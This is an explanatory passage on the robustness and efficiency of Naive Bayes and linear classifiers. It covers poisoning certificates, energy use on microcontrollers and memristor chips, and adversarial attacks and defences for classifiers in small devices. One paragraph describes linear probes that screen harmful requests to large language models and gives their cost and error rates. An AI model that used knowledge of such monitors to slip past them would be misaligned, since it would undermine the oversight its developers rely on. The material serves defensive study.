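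They also ranked predictions by a weighted combination of robustness and uncertainty. For Naive Bayes, the combination did better than either measure alone on only 4 of the 14 datasets. On five others, tuning gave robustness zero weight, so the combination matched the uncertainty measure.

The September 2026 experiments compared all three neighbourhoods on 11 datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of Naive Bayes on the predictions that were not rejected. Total uncertainty performs best among the measures that need ten models, judged by accuracy over all rejection rates.

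| Predictions rejected | Chi-squared | ε-contamination | Total variation | Total uncertainty | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 75% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 91.6% |

The differences are small, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure. The robustness values have the practical advantage of needing only the one trained model, whereas total uncertainty requires retraining.

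### What the robustness value guarantees against an attacker

The robustness value describes how the model treats one fixed set of features. It doesn't cover changes to the input, because a spammer who adds a word creates a different input with its own value. Detavernier and De Bock also distinguish robustness against errors in the model from robustness against manipulated features.

The value also applies to some poisoning attacks, although the papers don't present it that way. Suppose an attacker adds messages to the training data until they make up a share a of each class. The new frequency of a word in that class is (1 − a) times the old frequency plus a times its frequency in the attacker's messages. This is exactly ε-contamination with ε = a. If the filter doesn't smooth its counts, the "free offer" message therefore stays in the spam folder as long as the attacker supplies less than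 18.8% of the training mail in each class, whatever those messages contain. For the version with rare words, the guarantee holds only below 0.3%. The SpamBayes attack exploited the same weakness, since a few messages were enough to reverse the score of a rare word.

This guarantee covers added messages but not deleted ones, and it weakens if the attacker can also edit the input. Deleting "free" leaves odds of about 3 to 1 for spam, so the message is still classified as spam. But the deletion reduces the share of poison the prediction is certain to withstand from 18.8% to 8.1%.

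### Gaps in the training data

Training data often has missing values, such as a customer record without an income. These are usually filled in, but a hundred missing yes/no values can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang et al., 2024) shows how to decide whether Naive Bayes would make the same prediction however the values were filled in before training. If so, the data doesn't need to be repaired for that prediction.

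The method relies on two extreme cases for each class. Naive Bayes counts how many training examples in the class share each feature value with the input. The class gets its lowest possible support, meaning its prior probability times the product of the feature probabilities, if none of the missing values match the input. It gets its highest if all of them match. For a class with N of the n training examples, where Eⱼ examples match the input on feature j and Mⱼ have no value for it,

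lowest support = (N/n) Πⱼ (Eⱼ/N)

highest support = (N/n) Πⱼ [(Eⱼ + Mⱼ)/N]

The prediction is certain if the lowest possible support for one class exceeds the highest possible support for every other class. This test is exact because each training example belongs to only one class, so a single way of filling in the missing values can give one class its lowest support and another its highest.

Bian and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of nine examples and two features. One class has four examples and a lowest possible support of 4/9 × 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.17. The other has five examples and a highest possible support of 5/9 × 3/5 × 1/5 = 0.07. Because 0.17 is greater than 0.07, Naive Bayes predicts the first class however the missing values are filled in.

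Marco Ramoni and Paola Sebastiani had already studied this comparison in 2001. Bian and colleagues made it faster for many inputs by counting the training data once and storing the counts, rather than recounting for each input. They tested the method on ten datasets with 918 to 568,630 rows, after removing 20% to 80% of the values. For 16 inputs, stored counts made the check about 10 to 20 times as fast. For a single input, storing the counts could take more time than it saved. Both versions were much faster than training on 100 copies of the dataset with the missing values filled in at random, a method that can also miss a rare completion that changes the prediction.

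### The smallest number of altered values

The same framework measures resistance to poisoning. Bian and colleagues start with complete data and ask how few values an attacker must erase to make a prediction uncertain. They prove that this is also the smallest number of values the attacker must overwrite to change the prediction. If that number is 100, an attacker who alters 99 values can't succeed, even with full knowledge of the data and the classifier.

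For one input, a fast method finds the exact minimum number of changes needed to alter the prediction. The attacker can add values that match the input to a rival class or remove them from the predicted class, and the best attack does only one of these. In both cases, the attacker should target the feature with the fewest matches in that class, because raising a count from 1 to 2 doubles the class's support, whereas raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 1%.

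Plain Naive Bayes is weakest when few examples in the predicted class share some feature value with the input. If only three do, altering that value in all three reduces the support for the class to zero, and any rival class with some support wins, however strong the other evidence was. The study estimates probabilities directly from counts, without smoothing. Smoothing would keep the support above zero, so these minimums don't apply to a smoothed filter.

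Changing the predictions for several inputs at once is harder to plan. One altered value can affect every input that shares it, so the attacker wants a small set of alterations that together affect all the inputs. Bian and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete with three or more features. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Attacking the inputs one by one and combining the alterations works, but may use more alterations than necessary. The difficulty of finding the smallest set does little to protect the classifier, since an attacker only needs a set that is small enough.

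In the experiments, the exact method for one input always altered the smallest share of the data, and that share was often low. It varied between datasets, and a fitness club's records were much easier to poison than wine measurements.

The guarantee covers an attacker who overwrites feature values in existing records, such as someone with access to a customer database. It doesn't cover added records or changed labels, so it wouldn't apply to the attack on SpamBayes, where the attacker sent new messages.

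## What simple classifiers save in memory, energy and cost

Naive Bayes and linear classifiers need little memory and computation to run because they score each feature separately. For two classes, a linear classifier or a Naive Bayes classifier with yes/no features stores one weight per feature and a bias. With n features and k classes, either model needs at most k(n + 1) numbers. A neural network needs a weight for every connection between adjacent layers, so its memory grows with the product of their sizes.

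### Counting numbers and operations

*NBcoded* (Segurola-Gil, Zola and colleagues, 2021) compares classifiers that use nine measurements of a network connection to label it as normal or as an attack. Its neural network has two hidden layers of 100 units and, with a single output, 10 × 100 + 101 × 100 + 101 = 11,201 weights and biases.

Gaussian Naive Bayes learns a mean and a standard deviation for each feature in each class, which makes 36 numbers here, plus the class probabilities. A device needs to store only two numbers per feature and one constant, because each feature value x contributes ax² + bx + c to the log-odds, and all the constants c can be combined with the class probabilities into one number.

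| Model for nine measurements and two classes | Stored numbers | Multiplications per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 10 | 9 |
| Gaussian Naive Bayes | 19 | 18 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 100 | 11,201 | 11,000 |

At four bytes per number, the network takes about 45 KB and Gaussian Naive Bayes takes 76 bytes. The network also applies a nonlinear function at each of its 200 hidden units.

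A linear classifier with yes/no features only adds the weights of the features that are present, so it needs no multiplication. The Drebin malware detector's 10,000 weights would take 40 KB, and an app with 50 of those features would need only 50 additions. For the same features, a neural network with 100 units in its first layer would need a million weights for that layer alone.

### Replacing multiplication with addition

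Multiplying probabilities directly is awkward on a small processor. Some cheap microcontrollers have no multiplication circuit, and the products quickly become too small to store. A hundred probabilities of 0.01 multiply to 10⁻²⁰⁰, far below what a standard 32-bit floating-point number can represent.

Logarithms solve both problems by turning the product into a sum, as in the log-odds. The logarithms can be calculated once, after training, and rounded to whole numbers, so that the device only has to add integers. Suppose it stores each probability p as −8 log₂ p, so that every 8 units stand for one halving. For the words "free" and "offer" in the five-word filter, the calculation looks like this:

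| | Probability in spam | Stored integer | Probability in legitimate mail | Stored integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 0.40 | 11 | 0.05 | 35 |
| "offer" | 0.30 | 14 | 0.06 | 32 |
| Both words | 0.12 | 25 | 0.003 | 67 |

The class with the smaller total is more probable. The totals differ by 42 units, or 5.25 halvings, so the odds are 38 to 1 for spam. The exact odds are 40 to 1, so rounding lowers them by only about 5%.

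### A chip that multiplies with random bits

In an ordinary processor, fetching the stored probabilities from memory can take more energy than combining them. In *A Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine*, Harabi, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2021) reduced the energy used for fetching by building a chip that stores the probabilities beside the circuits that multiply them. Its memory consists of memristors, components whose electrical resistance can be set with a voltage pulse and stays the same when the power is off.

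The chip has 16 small memories in a four-by-four grid. Each row stands for a class and each column for an observation, such as a sensor reading. Each observation selects one stored probability from every memory in its column, and each row multiplies the probabilities selected for its class, as Naive Bayes does.

Conventional multipliers would take up too much space, so the chip uses stochastic computing, which represents a probability as a stream of random bits. In the stream for 0.4, each bit has a 40% chance of being 1. To multiply 0.4 by 0.3, the chip feeds both streams into an AND gate, a tiny circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the streams are independent, this happens 12% of the time, which matches the product, 0.12. Over 255 clock cycles, the gate outputs about 31 ones. The chip picks the class whose row produces the most ones.

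This method handles very small probabilities poorly. The product of 0.04 and 0.03 is 0.0012, so 255 cycles would usually produce no ones. Harabi and colleagues therefore divide all the probabilities in a column by the largest one. If 0.04 and 0.03 are the largest in their columns, both become 1. The division doesn't change the ranking of the classes, because it affects every class equally.

The design can also avoid counting overlapping evidence twice. If two sensors measure the same thing, they can share a column that stores the probability of each pair of readings. This takes more memory, since two sensors with eight possible readings each need 64 entries per class instead of 16.

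The fabricated chip has 2,048 memristors and 30,080 transistors. Simple pseudorandom number generators produced its bit streams, and its outputs matched Bayes' theorem once the researchers had chosen good starting values for the generators. The chip still worked when they halved the supply voltage from 1.2 to 0.6 volts, which cuts power consumption to about a quarter. Because the memristors keep their contents without power, a device could switch the chip off between decisions.

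### The gesture test

The fabricated chip was too small for a realistic task, so Harabi and colleagues designed a larger version with 24 memories and simulated its energy use. The task was to recognise whether a person had written a 1, a 2, a 3 or a signature in the air. Ten people recorded each gesture 25 to 27 times with an accelerometer, and the classifier used six features of each recording.

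In the simulation, recognising a gesture took about 2.5 nanojoules, 0.3 for reading the memory and 2.2 for the calculation. Accuracy was about 90%. The researchers also ran the classifier on an ordinary microcontroller, using integer additions of log-probabilities, and measured 10 microjoules per gesture. They describe this as 5,000 times as much energy, although the rounded figures give about 4,000.

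The comparison probably favors the chip, because the microcontroller figure was measured on a whole circuit board, while the chip figure comes from a simulation of the classifier circuit alone. But the difference is more than a thousandfold, so the chip would probably still use less even if the comparison were off by a large factor.

The AND gates and the wires that carry their results used 1% of the energy for the calculation. Generating and distributing the random numbers used 88%. Running fewer cycles therefore saves a lot of energy, and accepting a loss of one percentage point in accuracy cut energy use by a factor of 2.9.

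### The logarithmic version and sleep stages

In *The Logarithmic Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine*, Turck, Harabi and colleagues (2024) used integers like those in the "free offer" example instead of the random bits. Each memory holds 8-bit log-probabilities, and an adder replaces each AND gate. The smallest probability the chip can represent is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A calculation takes one clock cycle and needs no random numbers, but an adder uses much more energy per cycle than an AND gate.

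In simulations of the gesture task, both designs reached a top accuracy of 90%. The stochastic design used less energy when it stopped at the first 1 that any row produced, but its accuracy was then at most 84%.

The logarithmic design had a clearer advantage in recognising sleep stages. The classifier assigned each five-second segment of a night's recording to one of four stages: awake, REM sleep, light sleep or deep sleep. It used two measures of brain activity, one of muscle activity, and the stage it had assigned to the previous segment, which helps because people rarely change stage from one segment to the next.

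So the classifier also has to handle small probabilities. Suppose a change of stage has a probability of 0.005 and the other evidence contributes a factor of 0.2. The product is 0.001, so 255 random bits would probably contain no ones, and the stochastic machine would miss the change. The logarithmic machine stores 0.005 as 61 and adds it like any other number.

In simulations, the logarithmic design classified 73% of segments correctly, compared with 65% for the stochastic design with 8-bit probabilities. With 16-bit probabilities, the stochastic design reached up to 72%, but it was still only at 70% after 10,000 cycles.

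Turck and colleagues also fabricated a logarithmic chip and measured 72% accuracy on 1,000 segments. This is a modest test, since the segments and the training data all came from one person's recordings. The researchers used few measurements because the chip has only four inputs, and they didn't aim for the best possible accuracy.

### Low voltage and faulty memory

The logarithmic chip kept its 72% accuracy without recalibration when the supply voltage fell from 1.2 to 0.8 volts. At lower voltages, memory read errors appeared and accuracy declined. Both chips guard against such errors by storing each bit in a pair of memristors and comparing their resistances, so a drift that affects both memristors equally doesn't change the bit that is read.

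Turck and colleagues simulated random errors in the stored bits to see what happens when this protection fails. Both designs tolerated many errors, partly because different observations often provide overlapping evidence. The stochastic design tolerated more errors than the other.

The difference comes from how each design encodes a probability. In the stochastic design, an error in the most significant of the eight bits changes the stored probability by about 0.5. In the logarithmic design, the same error changes the stored integer by 128, which multiplies or divides the probability by 65,536 (2¹⁶) and can outweigh all the other evidence.

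Stochastic computing also limits the harm from a momentary fault in the calculation, such as one caused by radiation, because the fault spoils only one of 255 cycles. It doesn't limit the harm from memory errors in this way, because the chip reads each probability once and uses it for the whole calculation.

A memory error changes a learned probability, so Detavernier and De Bock's robustness values can show how large an error a prediction is certain to withstand. These simulations cover only random faults, and an attacker who could choose which bits to flip would do more damage.

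### Measurements on ordinary microcontrollers

Most small devices use standard microcontrollers, where simple classifiers can save a lot of energy. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026), a review of published measurements, describes a test in which a convolutional neural network used 657 microjoules per decision. This was about 52 times as much as an SVM used on the same task and device, so the SVM used roughly 13 microjoules. Turning on the processor's cache cut the network's consumption to 132 microjoules without changing the model.

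Specialized hardware can also narrow the gap. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025) reports that a convolutional network for a heart-monitoring patch needed 606 microjoules and 80 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor core. The network needed 86 microjoules and 21 milliseconds on a neural network accelerator in the same microcontroller.

A classifier can be so small that its memory use and running time hardly matter. The train detector in *Cost-Effective Train Presence Detection and Alerting Using Resource-Constrained Devices* uses a model with two parameters, which take up 8 bytes. On an ESP32, a cheap and widely used microcontroller, the model makes a decision in 4.53 microseconds. Collecting and preparing the data takes 2 seconds, and sending the result by radio takes up to 0.3 seconds, so a faster classifier would not noticeably shorten the response time.

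Naive Bayes is often among the smallest and fastest models. In *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection*, it took up 2.2 KB, while a combination of all the classifiers tested took up 1.2 MB. On a standard computer, Naive Bayes needed 0.001 milliseconds per decision and the combination needed 0.334 milliseconds. The review *Electromyography Signals in Embedded Systems* covers microcontrollers that recognise gestures from muscle signals, and the shortest processing time it reports comes from a study that used Naive Bayes.

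### When Naive Bayes is slower

Naive Bayes isn't always the most efficient choice. In *PoHAR*, Karmakar, Reddy and Chakraborty (2026) used air-quality sensors to recognise household activities and ran five classifiers on an ESP32. The table shows four of them. The last column gives energy, calculated by multiplying the average time by the device's average power while running each model.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average time | Approximate energy per decision |
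|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 93.56% | 9 µs | 2.5 µJ |
| Random forest | 97.41% | 34 µs | 9 µJ |
| Small neural network | 49.45% | 89 µs | 27 µJ |
| Gaussian Naive Bayes | 48.28% | 356 µs | 101 µJ |

Gaussian Naive Bayes was the slowest and least accurate model. Power draw hardly varied between models, from 272 to 308 milliwatts, so nearly all the difference in energy came from how long each model ran.

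Karmakar and colleagues blame the ESP32's limited support for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large or small numbers. Gaussian Naive Bayes needs this arithmetic for every feature in every class, whereas a decision tree only compares a few integers with thresholds. They also had to convert the sensor data to integers, which they think contributed to the poor results of Naive Bayes and the neural network. The 48% may therefore reflect this implementation more than what Naive Bayes can achieve on the task.

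The gesture classifier avoided the problem by calculating its Gaussian curves in advance. It divided each feature's range into 512 steps and stored a value for each step and class. With six features and four classes, these values take 12 KB at one byte each, while the means and standard deviations alone would take 192 bytes. Storing the values therefore saves time if the device has enough memory.

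Neural networks can also be very small. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a 566-byte recurrent network, a type that processes a signal step by step. The network handles 50 readings per second on a microcontroller with no multiplication circuit. A simple classifier's advantage over a standard network may shrink a lot when engineers compress the network this heavily.

### What NBcoded gives up in accuracy

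NBcoded is an attempt to make Naive Bayes more accurate while keeping it small. An encoder, a small neural network, first compresses the nine measurements of a network connection into six numbers. Gaussian Naive Bayes then classifies the connection from those numbers.

To train the encoder, Segurola-Gil and colleagues attached a second network, trained to reconstruct the original measurements from the compressed ones, and discarded it afterward. They suggest that the encoder removes noise and makes the independence assumption less harmful by combining related measurements. As support, they note that the encoder did not help a neural network or a random forest, neither of which makes that assumption.

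They tested the classifiers on about two million connections from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of normal traffic and simulated attacks.

| Classifier | F1 score | Size on disk | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Naive Bayes alone | 92.8% | not reported | not reported |
| NBcoded | 94.3% | 15 KB | 169 s |
| Neural network | 95.2% | 46 KB | 283 s |
| Random forest | 96.5% | 94,047 KB | 218 s |

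NBcoded's F1 score is 2.2 percentage points lower than the random forest's, but the forest takes up about 6,000 times as much space. NBcoded scores 0.9 points lower than the neural network, and its file is a third of the size.

The file sizes probably understate NBcoded's advantage over the neural network. NBcoded's encoder has 134 weights and biases, and Naive Bayes with six features needs 13 numbers, so the whole model could fit in less than 600 bytes. Most of its 15 KB file must be overhead from the file format, whereas the neural network's 11,201 numbers account for nearly all of its 46 KB.

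Naive Bayes alone needs only 19 numbers for this task. Adding the encoder raises F1 by 1.5 points but makes the model nearly eight times as large. Segurola-Gil and colleagues ran all their tests on a Windows PC and left tests on small devices for later, so NBcoded's speed and energy use on a microcontroller are unknown.

### Linear classifiers inside large language models

Linear classifiers also save computation in some of the largest AI systems, where developers use them as "probes" to screen for harmful requests. A probe reads activations, numbers the language model has already computed while processing the text, so the only extra computation is a weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate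 small language model. In a month-long test on real traffic at the AI company Anthropic, a probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal and cost about a fortieth as much as checking every exchange with a language model. But a plain linear probe makes more mistakes than a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary requests count most, of 6.18% for a linear probe and 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best nonlinear probes came close to Flash, at about 2.5%, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a nonlinear probe and sending only the uncertain cases to Flash gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though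 the difference in error was within the margin of uncertainty.

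## Attacks on classifiers that run in small devices

Small devices often run classifiers where their owners can't watch them. An attacker who gets hold of such a device, or buys an identical one, can do things that a spammer writing to Hotmail users could not. The attacker might want to fool that particular device, such as a home meter, or prepare inputs that fool others of the same model.

### What an attacker can do with the device in hand

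The attacker can test the device as often as they like. If they can set each feature freely, they can use line searches to recover the weights of a linear classifier with nine features in roughly 100 tests. At two seconds per decision, this takes a little over three minutes.

The attacker may also be able to read the weights from the device. The review *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* warns that storing an encryption key on a chip doesn't by itself protect the key from attackers who measure the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing, or who cause faults. Weights stored on a chip are probably vulnerable to the same attacks. If the manufacturer loads the same weights into every unit, an attacker who reads them from one unit knows the weights in all of them.

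Finally, the attacker can manipulate what the sensor measures, for instance by shaking an accelerometer or shining a light into a camera. This is less precise than editing data, because one movement changes many features at once. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) note that most research alters the data digitally, as their own tests do. Results from digital tests assume finer control than many real attackers have.

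Frequent retraining protected the Hotmail filters, but microcontrollers normally run a finished model without learning from new data, so a successful disguise keeps working until the manufacturer ships an update. However, an attacker can't poison the model through a device that doesn't learn from new data.

An outdated detector can also fail without being attacked. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on one industrial network and tested them on two others. The two best detectors relied mainly on broad categories of network port. The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one test network, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the other. Fine-tuning on a few examples from a new network helped some models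 much more than others.

### Few attack tests of simple classifiers

Many studies of intrusion detection for small devices include simple classifiers but don't test them on traffic that an attacker has disguised. For example, *LiteShield* (2026) compares Naive Bayes, logistic regression and an SVM with three other classifiers on accuracy, false alarms, model size, speed and memory. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Classifiers for Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (Nawasra and Abualkibash, 2026) compares the same three with two tree-based methods by cross-validation, which tests a classifier only on held-back records from the same collection.

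Studies that attack intrusion detectors for small devices often leave out simple linear and probabilistic classifiers. Hakim and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against a decision tree and three small neural networks, using only 100 records. A model's robustness to this attack was unrelated to how well it worked on traffic from other networks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* attacked a random forest and deep networks, and found that rare kinds of malicious traffic often became undetectable.

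In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) altered motion data to fool a neural network, then tested it on other models, including logistic regression and a support vector classifier. Attacks usually transferred well when any wrong activity would do, but those aimed at a particular wrong activity succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time. Success fell sharply when the two models had learned from very different data, a problem that an attacker with an identical device may avoid. Because the attacks were transferred from another model, they don't measure what an attacker who has read the target's weights could do.

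### Calculating the worst case from the stored numbers

For a small classifier, a designer can often calculate the worst case instead of relying on an attack to find it. The detectors tested by Hakim and colleagues use only four yes/no flags plus the source port, destination port and protocol, each sorted into four categories. That makes 16 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible inputs, so a program could check them all for any kind of model. The HopSkipJump attack instead searches among fractional values that no real packet can have.

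Naive Bayes allows a similar calculation even when there are too many inputs to list. Suppose a machine monitor uses three sensors to distinguish a fault from normal running, and the two are equally common. It stores log-probabilities as integers, scaled so that 8 units double the odds. The table shows how much each reading contributes in favour of a fault when the attacker can move every reading by one level.

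| Sensor | One level lower | Actual reading | One level higher | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | +10 | +22 | +25 | +10 |
| Temperature | +3 | +14 | +20 | +3 |
| Sound | −9 | +5 | +8 | −9 |
| Total | | +41 | | +4 |

The odds of a fault fall from about 35:1 to 1.4:1, but the monitor still reports the fault. This is a certificate for changes of one level, and it holds even if the attacker has read every stored number.

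With more classes, the designer repeats the calculation for each rival class. The gesture classifier in the previous section has six features and four classes, so it would need only 11 × 6 × 3 = 198 comparisons per prediction to check all changes of up to five of its 512 steps in either direction. All six features come from the same movement, so an attacker may not be able to produce the calculated worst case. The certificate would still be valid, but it might understate the classifier's robustness.

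### Neural networks with rounded numbers

Neural networks on microcontrollers often store their weights and intermediate results as 8-bit or 16-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This rounding, called quantisation, saves memory and time. Costa and Pinto tested its effect on robustness with ten attacks on three image networks, which recognised common objects, people and coffee plant diseases.

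Six of the attacks need exact gradients, which the integer networks don't provide, so the researchers altered images to fool the 32-bit version, rounded the results and gave them to the integer networks. The other four attacks could also target the integer networks directly. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%.

| Attack | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
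| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, aimed at each version | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, made on the 32-bit version | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack, aimed at each version | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| DeepFool, made on the 32-bit version | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, made on the 32-bit version | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. It hardly worked when run directly on the 8-bit network, but images made on the 32-bit version cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9%. Rounding can erase the effect of a small change, so the output stays the same and gives no information about which changes to keep. The same problem made some kernel SVMs look robust.

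Costa and Pinto conclude that rounding also moves inputs further from the decision boundary. Part of their evidence is that Boundary Attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 1.38 on the 8-bit network, compared with 0.19 on the 32-bit one. But AutoAttack cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8% with changes that averaged 0.17 before rounding, so for most images the boundary must have been much closer than Boundary Attack's average of 1.38.

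Rounding can also make a change larger. Suppose a device rounds inputs to the nearest 0.1 and runs the earlier linear classifier, with the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.5, on the input (2, 1). If an attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.04 each, rounding removes both changes. If the attacker uses 0.06 instead, each change is rounded up to 0.1, and the score falls by 0.7 instead of 0.42. An attacker who knows the rounding step can choose changes that remain after rounding.

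### Defences for rounded networks

Costa and Pinto also tested six defences, four of which change how the network is trained and add no work on the device. Adversarial training with PGD raised the 8-bit network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 73.2%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.5% to 81.8%. Another strong attack, Carlini–Wagner, still cut accuracy to 18.0%, though it had to make larger changes to the images than before. Every training defence that worked on the 32-bit network also worked on the integer versions.

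The other two defences clean the image before it reaches the network. They worked well against small changes but failed as the changes grew. The researchers prepared these attacks against undefended networks, so an attacker who knew about the cleaning step might do better. One of the cleaning methods uses a neural network so large that the researchers could test it only on the smallest images.

*Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025) restricted each weight in a neural network to three values. This shrank the network from 4,496 KB to 410 KB, small enough for a microcontroller with 1 MB of storage. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 75.2% to 80.6% in the best version.

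They argue that their training method also limits the network's Jacobian, the table of rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. In a linear classifier, these rates are the weights, so limiting them works like the linear SVM's penalty on large weights. However, their proof shows only that training calculates these rates, which ordinary neural network training also does without necessarily making them smaller.

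The test results are mixed. *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported average accuracy under attack 8.3% higher than a standard benchmark network's on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% higher on spoken commands. In the 2025 tests, the benchmark network generally did better on CIFAR-10, with and without attacks. On photographs of house numbers, the three-value network did better against three attacks and worse against three others, and it kept its advantage on spoken commands.

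The main comparison allowed Square Attack only ten steps, so accuracy under that attack is weak evidence of robustness. The networks also had different designs, which makes it hard to tell how much the weights limited to three values contributed.

### What defences cost in energy and time

A designer can make the model more robust before shipping it or add a defence that runs with every decision. Adjusting the weights a linear classifier already uses adds no operations, and setting some of them to zero can remove operations. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, dropping the weak ones leaves one multiplication instead of 101, and the device may need fewer sensors. If an attacker can change a few features completely, the device may need to use more features so that the weight can be spread across them.

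In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) measured how much energy defences use on a chip that runs a spiking neural network. The network's units communicate by brief pulses, and the chip consumes energy mainly when pulses occur. The network's task was to detect faults in sensor data from a simulated lunar rover. An attack succeeded if it made a fault look normal, either by changing the inputs with PGD or by shifting the timing of the pulses. Each row of the table adds a defence to those above it.

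| Defences | PGD success | Timing attack success | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ |
| Encode inputs as probabilities over pulse patterns | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ |
| Raise a unit's threshold after it fires | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ |
| Slow learning where weights fluctuate | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ |

The network used 6.4% less energy with all three defences than with none, because it produced fewer pulses. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed. But the measurements cover only the chip's board, and a separate computer did the extra input encoding, so the whole system may not have saved energy. Kaczmarek adds that an ordinary processor probably wouldn't save energy this way. He tested one chip on one task, with digital attacks only.

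Paul and Zuzak (2026) use a device's power consumption to detect attacks. Their system, AdvScan, measures the voltage across a small resistor in the power supply while a neural network runs. It compares this signal with recordings from normal inputs of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be due to chance. In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, it missed 40 altered inputs and raised no false alarms.

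The network took 0.96 milliseconds per decision, and checking the signal on the same microcontroller added about 1.64 milliseconds. If the processor drew the same power throughout, each decision would use about 2.7 times as much energy with the check as without it. A separate chip can do the check without delaying the decision, but the device may then act on an altered input before the chip raises an alarm.

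Paul and Zuzak also tested attackers who knew about the detector and weakened their changes until it stopped raising alarms. In 500 trials per attack, no input both fooled the network and avoided detection. These attackers varied only the strength of their changes and didn't search for inputs with a normal power signal. Paul and Zuzak also assumed that attackers have no physical access to the device. Someone holding it could tamper with the sensor that measures power, or use the power signal to learn about the model. Ageing components can cause false alarms, and fixing this requires new recordings from normal inputs, which may be impractical for an unattended device.

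### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The memristor chips in the previous section tolerated many random memory errors, but this doesn't prove that they would resist an attacker. In a logarithmic version of the gesture classifier, the tables contain 98,304 bits. Each decision uses 24 stored values, one for each combination of feature and class, so a random error has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting the most significant bit of one of them. An attacker who could choose which bit to flip would hit one every time. Testing with random memory errors also doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who can only change the inputs and looks for readings that produce the wrong answer.

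Random noise in the calculation gives a linear classifier little protection. Suppose the score of 3.5 in the earlier two-feature example has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker changes each feature by 0.6, the average score falls to −0.7, and the classifier is right 24% of the time, whereas without noise it would always be wrong. But if the attacker changes each feature by only 0.4, the average score is 0.7, and the noise causes errors 24% of the time that would not otherwise occur. If the attacker changes each feature by 0.8, the classifier is right only 2% of the time.

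Noise may help deep networks more, because it can also disrupt the attacker's search. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested this on an IBM chip that stores weights as electrical conductances, which differ slightly from their intended values and fluctuate during use. Running a CIFAR-10 network on the chip reduced its accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, to 84.3%, but it resisted all three attacks tested better than the digital versions did. In simulations, noise added to the outputs of the chip's memory arrays protected the network better than noise in the weights, when both reduced accuracy by the same amount. It made no difference whether the noise stayed fixed or changed with each calculation.

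The attacks in that comparison used a software model of the chip. The researchers then gave the attacker full access to the hardware. The attacker could run 2,000 calculations on each memory array, estimate the actual weights from the outputs, and use them to calculate gradients. These attacks were more effective, but the chip still resisted them better than a simulated digital accelerator did. The attacks used mostly default settings and might be stronger if they averaged over many noisy runs, which helped attacks against diffusion defences.

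Adversarial inputs made for one analogue chip are specific to that chip, which makes it harder to attack many devices at once. Lammie and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as engineers reduce noise to improve accuracy.
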